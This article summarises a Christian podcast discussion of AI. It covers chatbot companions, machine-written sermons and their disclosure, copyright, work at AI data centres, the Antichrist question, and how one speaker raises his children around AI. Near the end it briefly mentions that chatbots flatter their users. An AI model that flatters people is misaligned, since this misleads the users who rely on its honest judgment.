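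James had been more hopeful in the marriage essay, where he wrote that AI, like pornography, would not satisfy people and would leave them feeling uncared for, which gave churches an opportunity. In *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?*, the Harvard scholar VanderWeele assumes instead that chatbots may relieve loneliness for a while and still do harm. He concludes that relational chatbots weaken our capacity for relationships and that we should eliminate them. James has not called for a ban. He wants pastors and parents to have an answer ready when someone asks "Why can't I?", because no single verse of the Bible forbids an AI girlfriend.

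### Sermons, songs and other people's words

Tully asked whether God could work through a sermon that a machine had written, if the hearer didn't know. James said yes, pointing out that people have come to faith through gospel tracts without knowing who wrote them. He also said that it was not a sin to enjoy an AI-generated song or to find such a sermon encouraging, and that he did not want to bind anyone's conscience.

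He advised against making a habit of it, though. A preacher chooses words because of his own experience and his listeners' needs, and sometimes an unfamiliar phrase makes the gospel clear to someone. People often write songs and poems because they want to hear something that nobody has written yet. James fears that they will stop if a machine can satisfy that want at once. Morris took a stricter view of art, arguing that nothing can be art without a conscious intention behind it.

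James wants a pastor who reads out words from an LLM to tell the congregation, and he said that not telling them is "a problem". He could sympathise with a pastor who disclosed it, though he wouldn't have done it himself. He wasn't talking about using an LLM for outlines or timelines. His rule in the article sounds stricter, since he wrote that technology can amplify human preaching but cannot replace it. The two positions are compatible, because God might use a sermon that the pastor should not have preached.

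James's case for disclosure is partly about credit. He said that a pastor who quotes an LLM has no idea whom he is quoting. This is true when the model reproduces a passage from its training text. More often the model puts together a new sentence from many sources, so there is no single author to find.

A listener in Melbourne asked about companies that train models on copyrighted work without permission. Morris treated this mainly as theft, and compared the output to a copy of Tolkien with every fourth word changed. James agreed that there was something "tragically wrong" when a company takes work that took someone years and gives nothing back. But he also blamed people for getting used to handing their lives over to social media companies, and included himself because he had posted pictures of his children. He warned that Christians will answer to God for every word they use, and that it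 will be no excuse to say they couldn't have known whose it was. Neither man discussed what copyright law requires. Both work for a book publisher, which has an interest in the question.

### Work, politics and the end times

A listener who worked at the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, part of a $500 billion AI building project, asked whether it was wrong to keep his job. James would not tell him. He believes that wisdom is particular and embodied, so no machine "or podcast guest" could settle the matter, and he sent the man to his pastor, friends and church. He also warned Christians not to invent duties where Scripture is silent, and not to talk themselves out of a troubled conscience.

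James is more concerned about what AI does to people's thinking at work. In the Desiring God article, he described a boss who expects everyone to use AI for speed. He drew on Cal Newport's *Slow Productivity* to argue that valuable work often comes from stepping back and thinking a question through, and that a quick answer from an LLM could take that ability away from a team.

He does not think resistance is futile. He said that hardly anyone objected ten years ago to giving a small child an iPad, but that authors, academics and legislators now want limits. This change also qualifies his theory, because it shows that a step that once seemed normal can stop seeming normal.

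He says little more than that about politics. He observed that no individual can control what Congress does, and he endorsed no law. Morris was the one who discussed regulation, and he distinguished consumer products, which he thought companies were testing on the public, from military uses, in which America might have to stay ahead of China. James has taken no known position on whether AI systems could escape human control, or on how developers should align them with human wishes. He complains that chatbots flatter people, a problem alignment researchers also study, but he raises it as a reason for users to be careful. In the Desiring God article he chose not to speculate about AI's worst dangers, which is not evidence that he thinks they are small.

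The podcast came closest to the subject when it took a question from Idaho about whether AI is the Antichrist. Morris said he had heard similar claims about new developments all his life. James believes in demons but thinks they work mainly through lies, so he doesn't expect a spirit to come out of the screen. He fears that people will spend their working days looking at false images and statements, as they already do on social media. His main example was again the lies that men and women read about each other, which he thinks keep them from marrying and having children.

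### What James tells his children

James wants his young children to know that AI is a computer system and not a person, and that their father and some of his friends use it sometimes. He does not want to ban it so fiercely that it becomes fascinating. He thinks evangelical parents have made that mistake with sex, by surrounding it with so much mystery that a teenager's first encounter with it is overwhelming.

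He also doesn't want them to form attachments to chatbots, or to wonder why anyone would look in a book when they could ask an LLM. Morris had said children of every generation need to play outdoors, use their bodies and make friends in person before they take up new technology. James agreed, and said he wanted his own family to learn how to play, talk to each other and look things up in a book.
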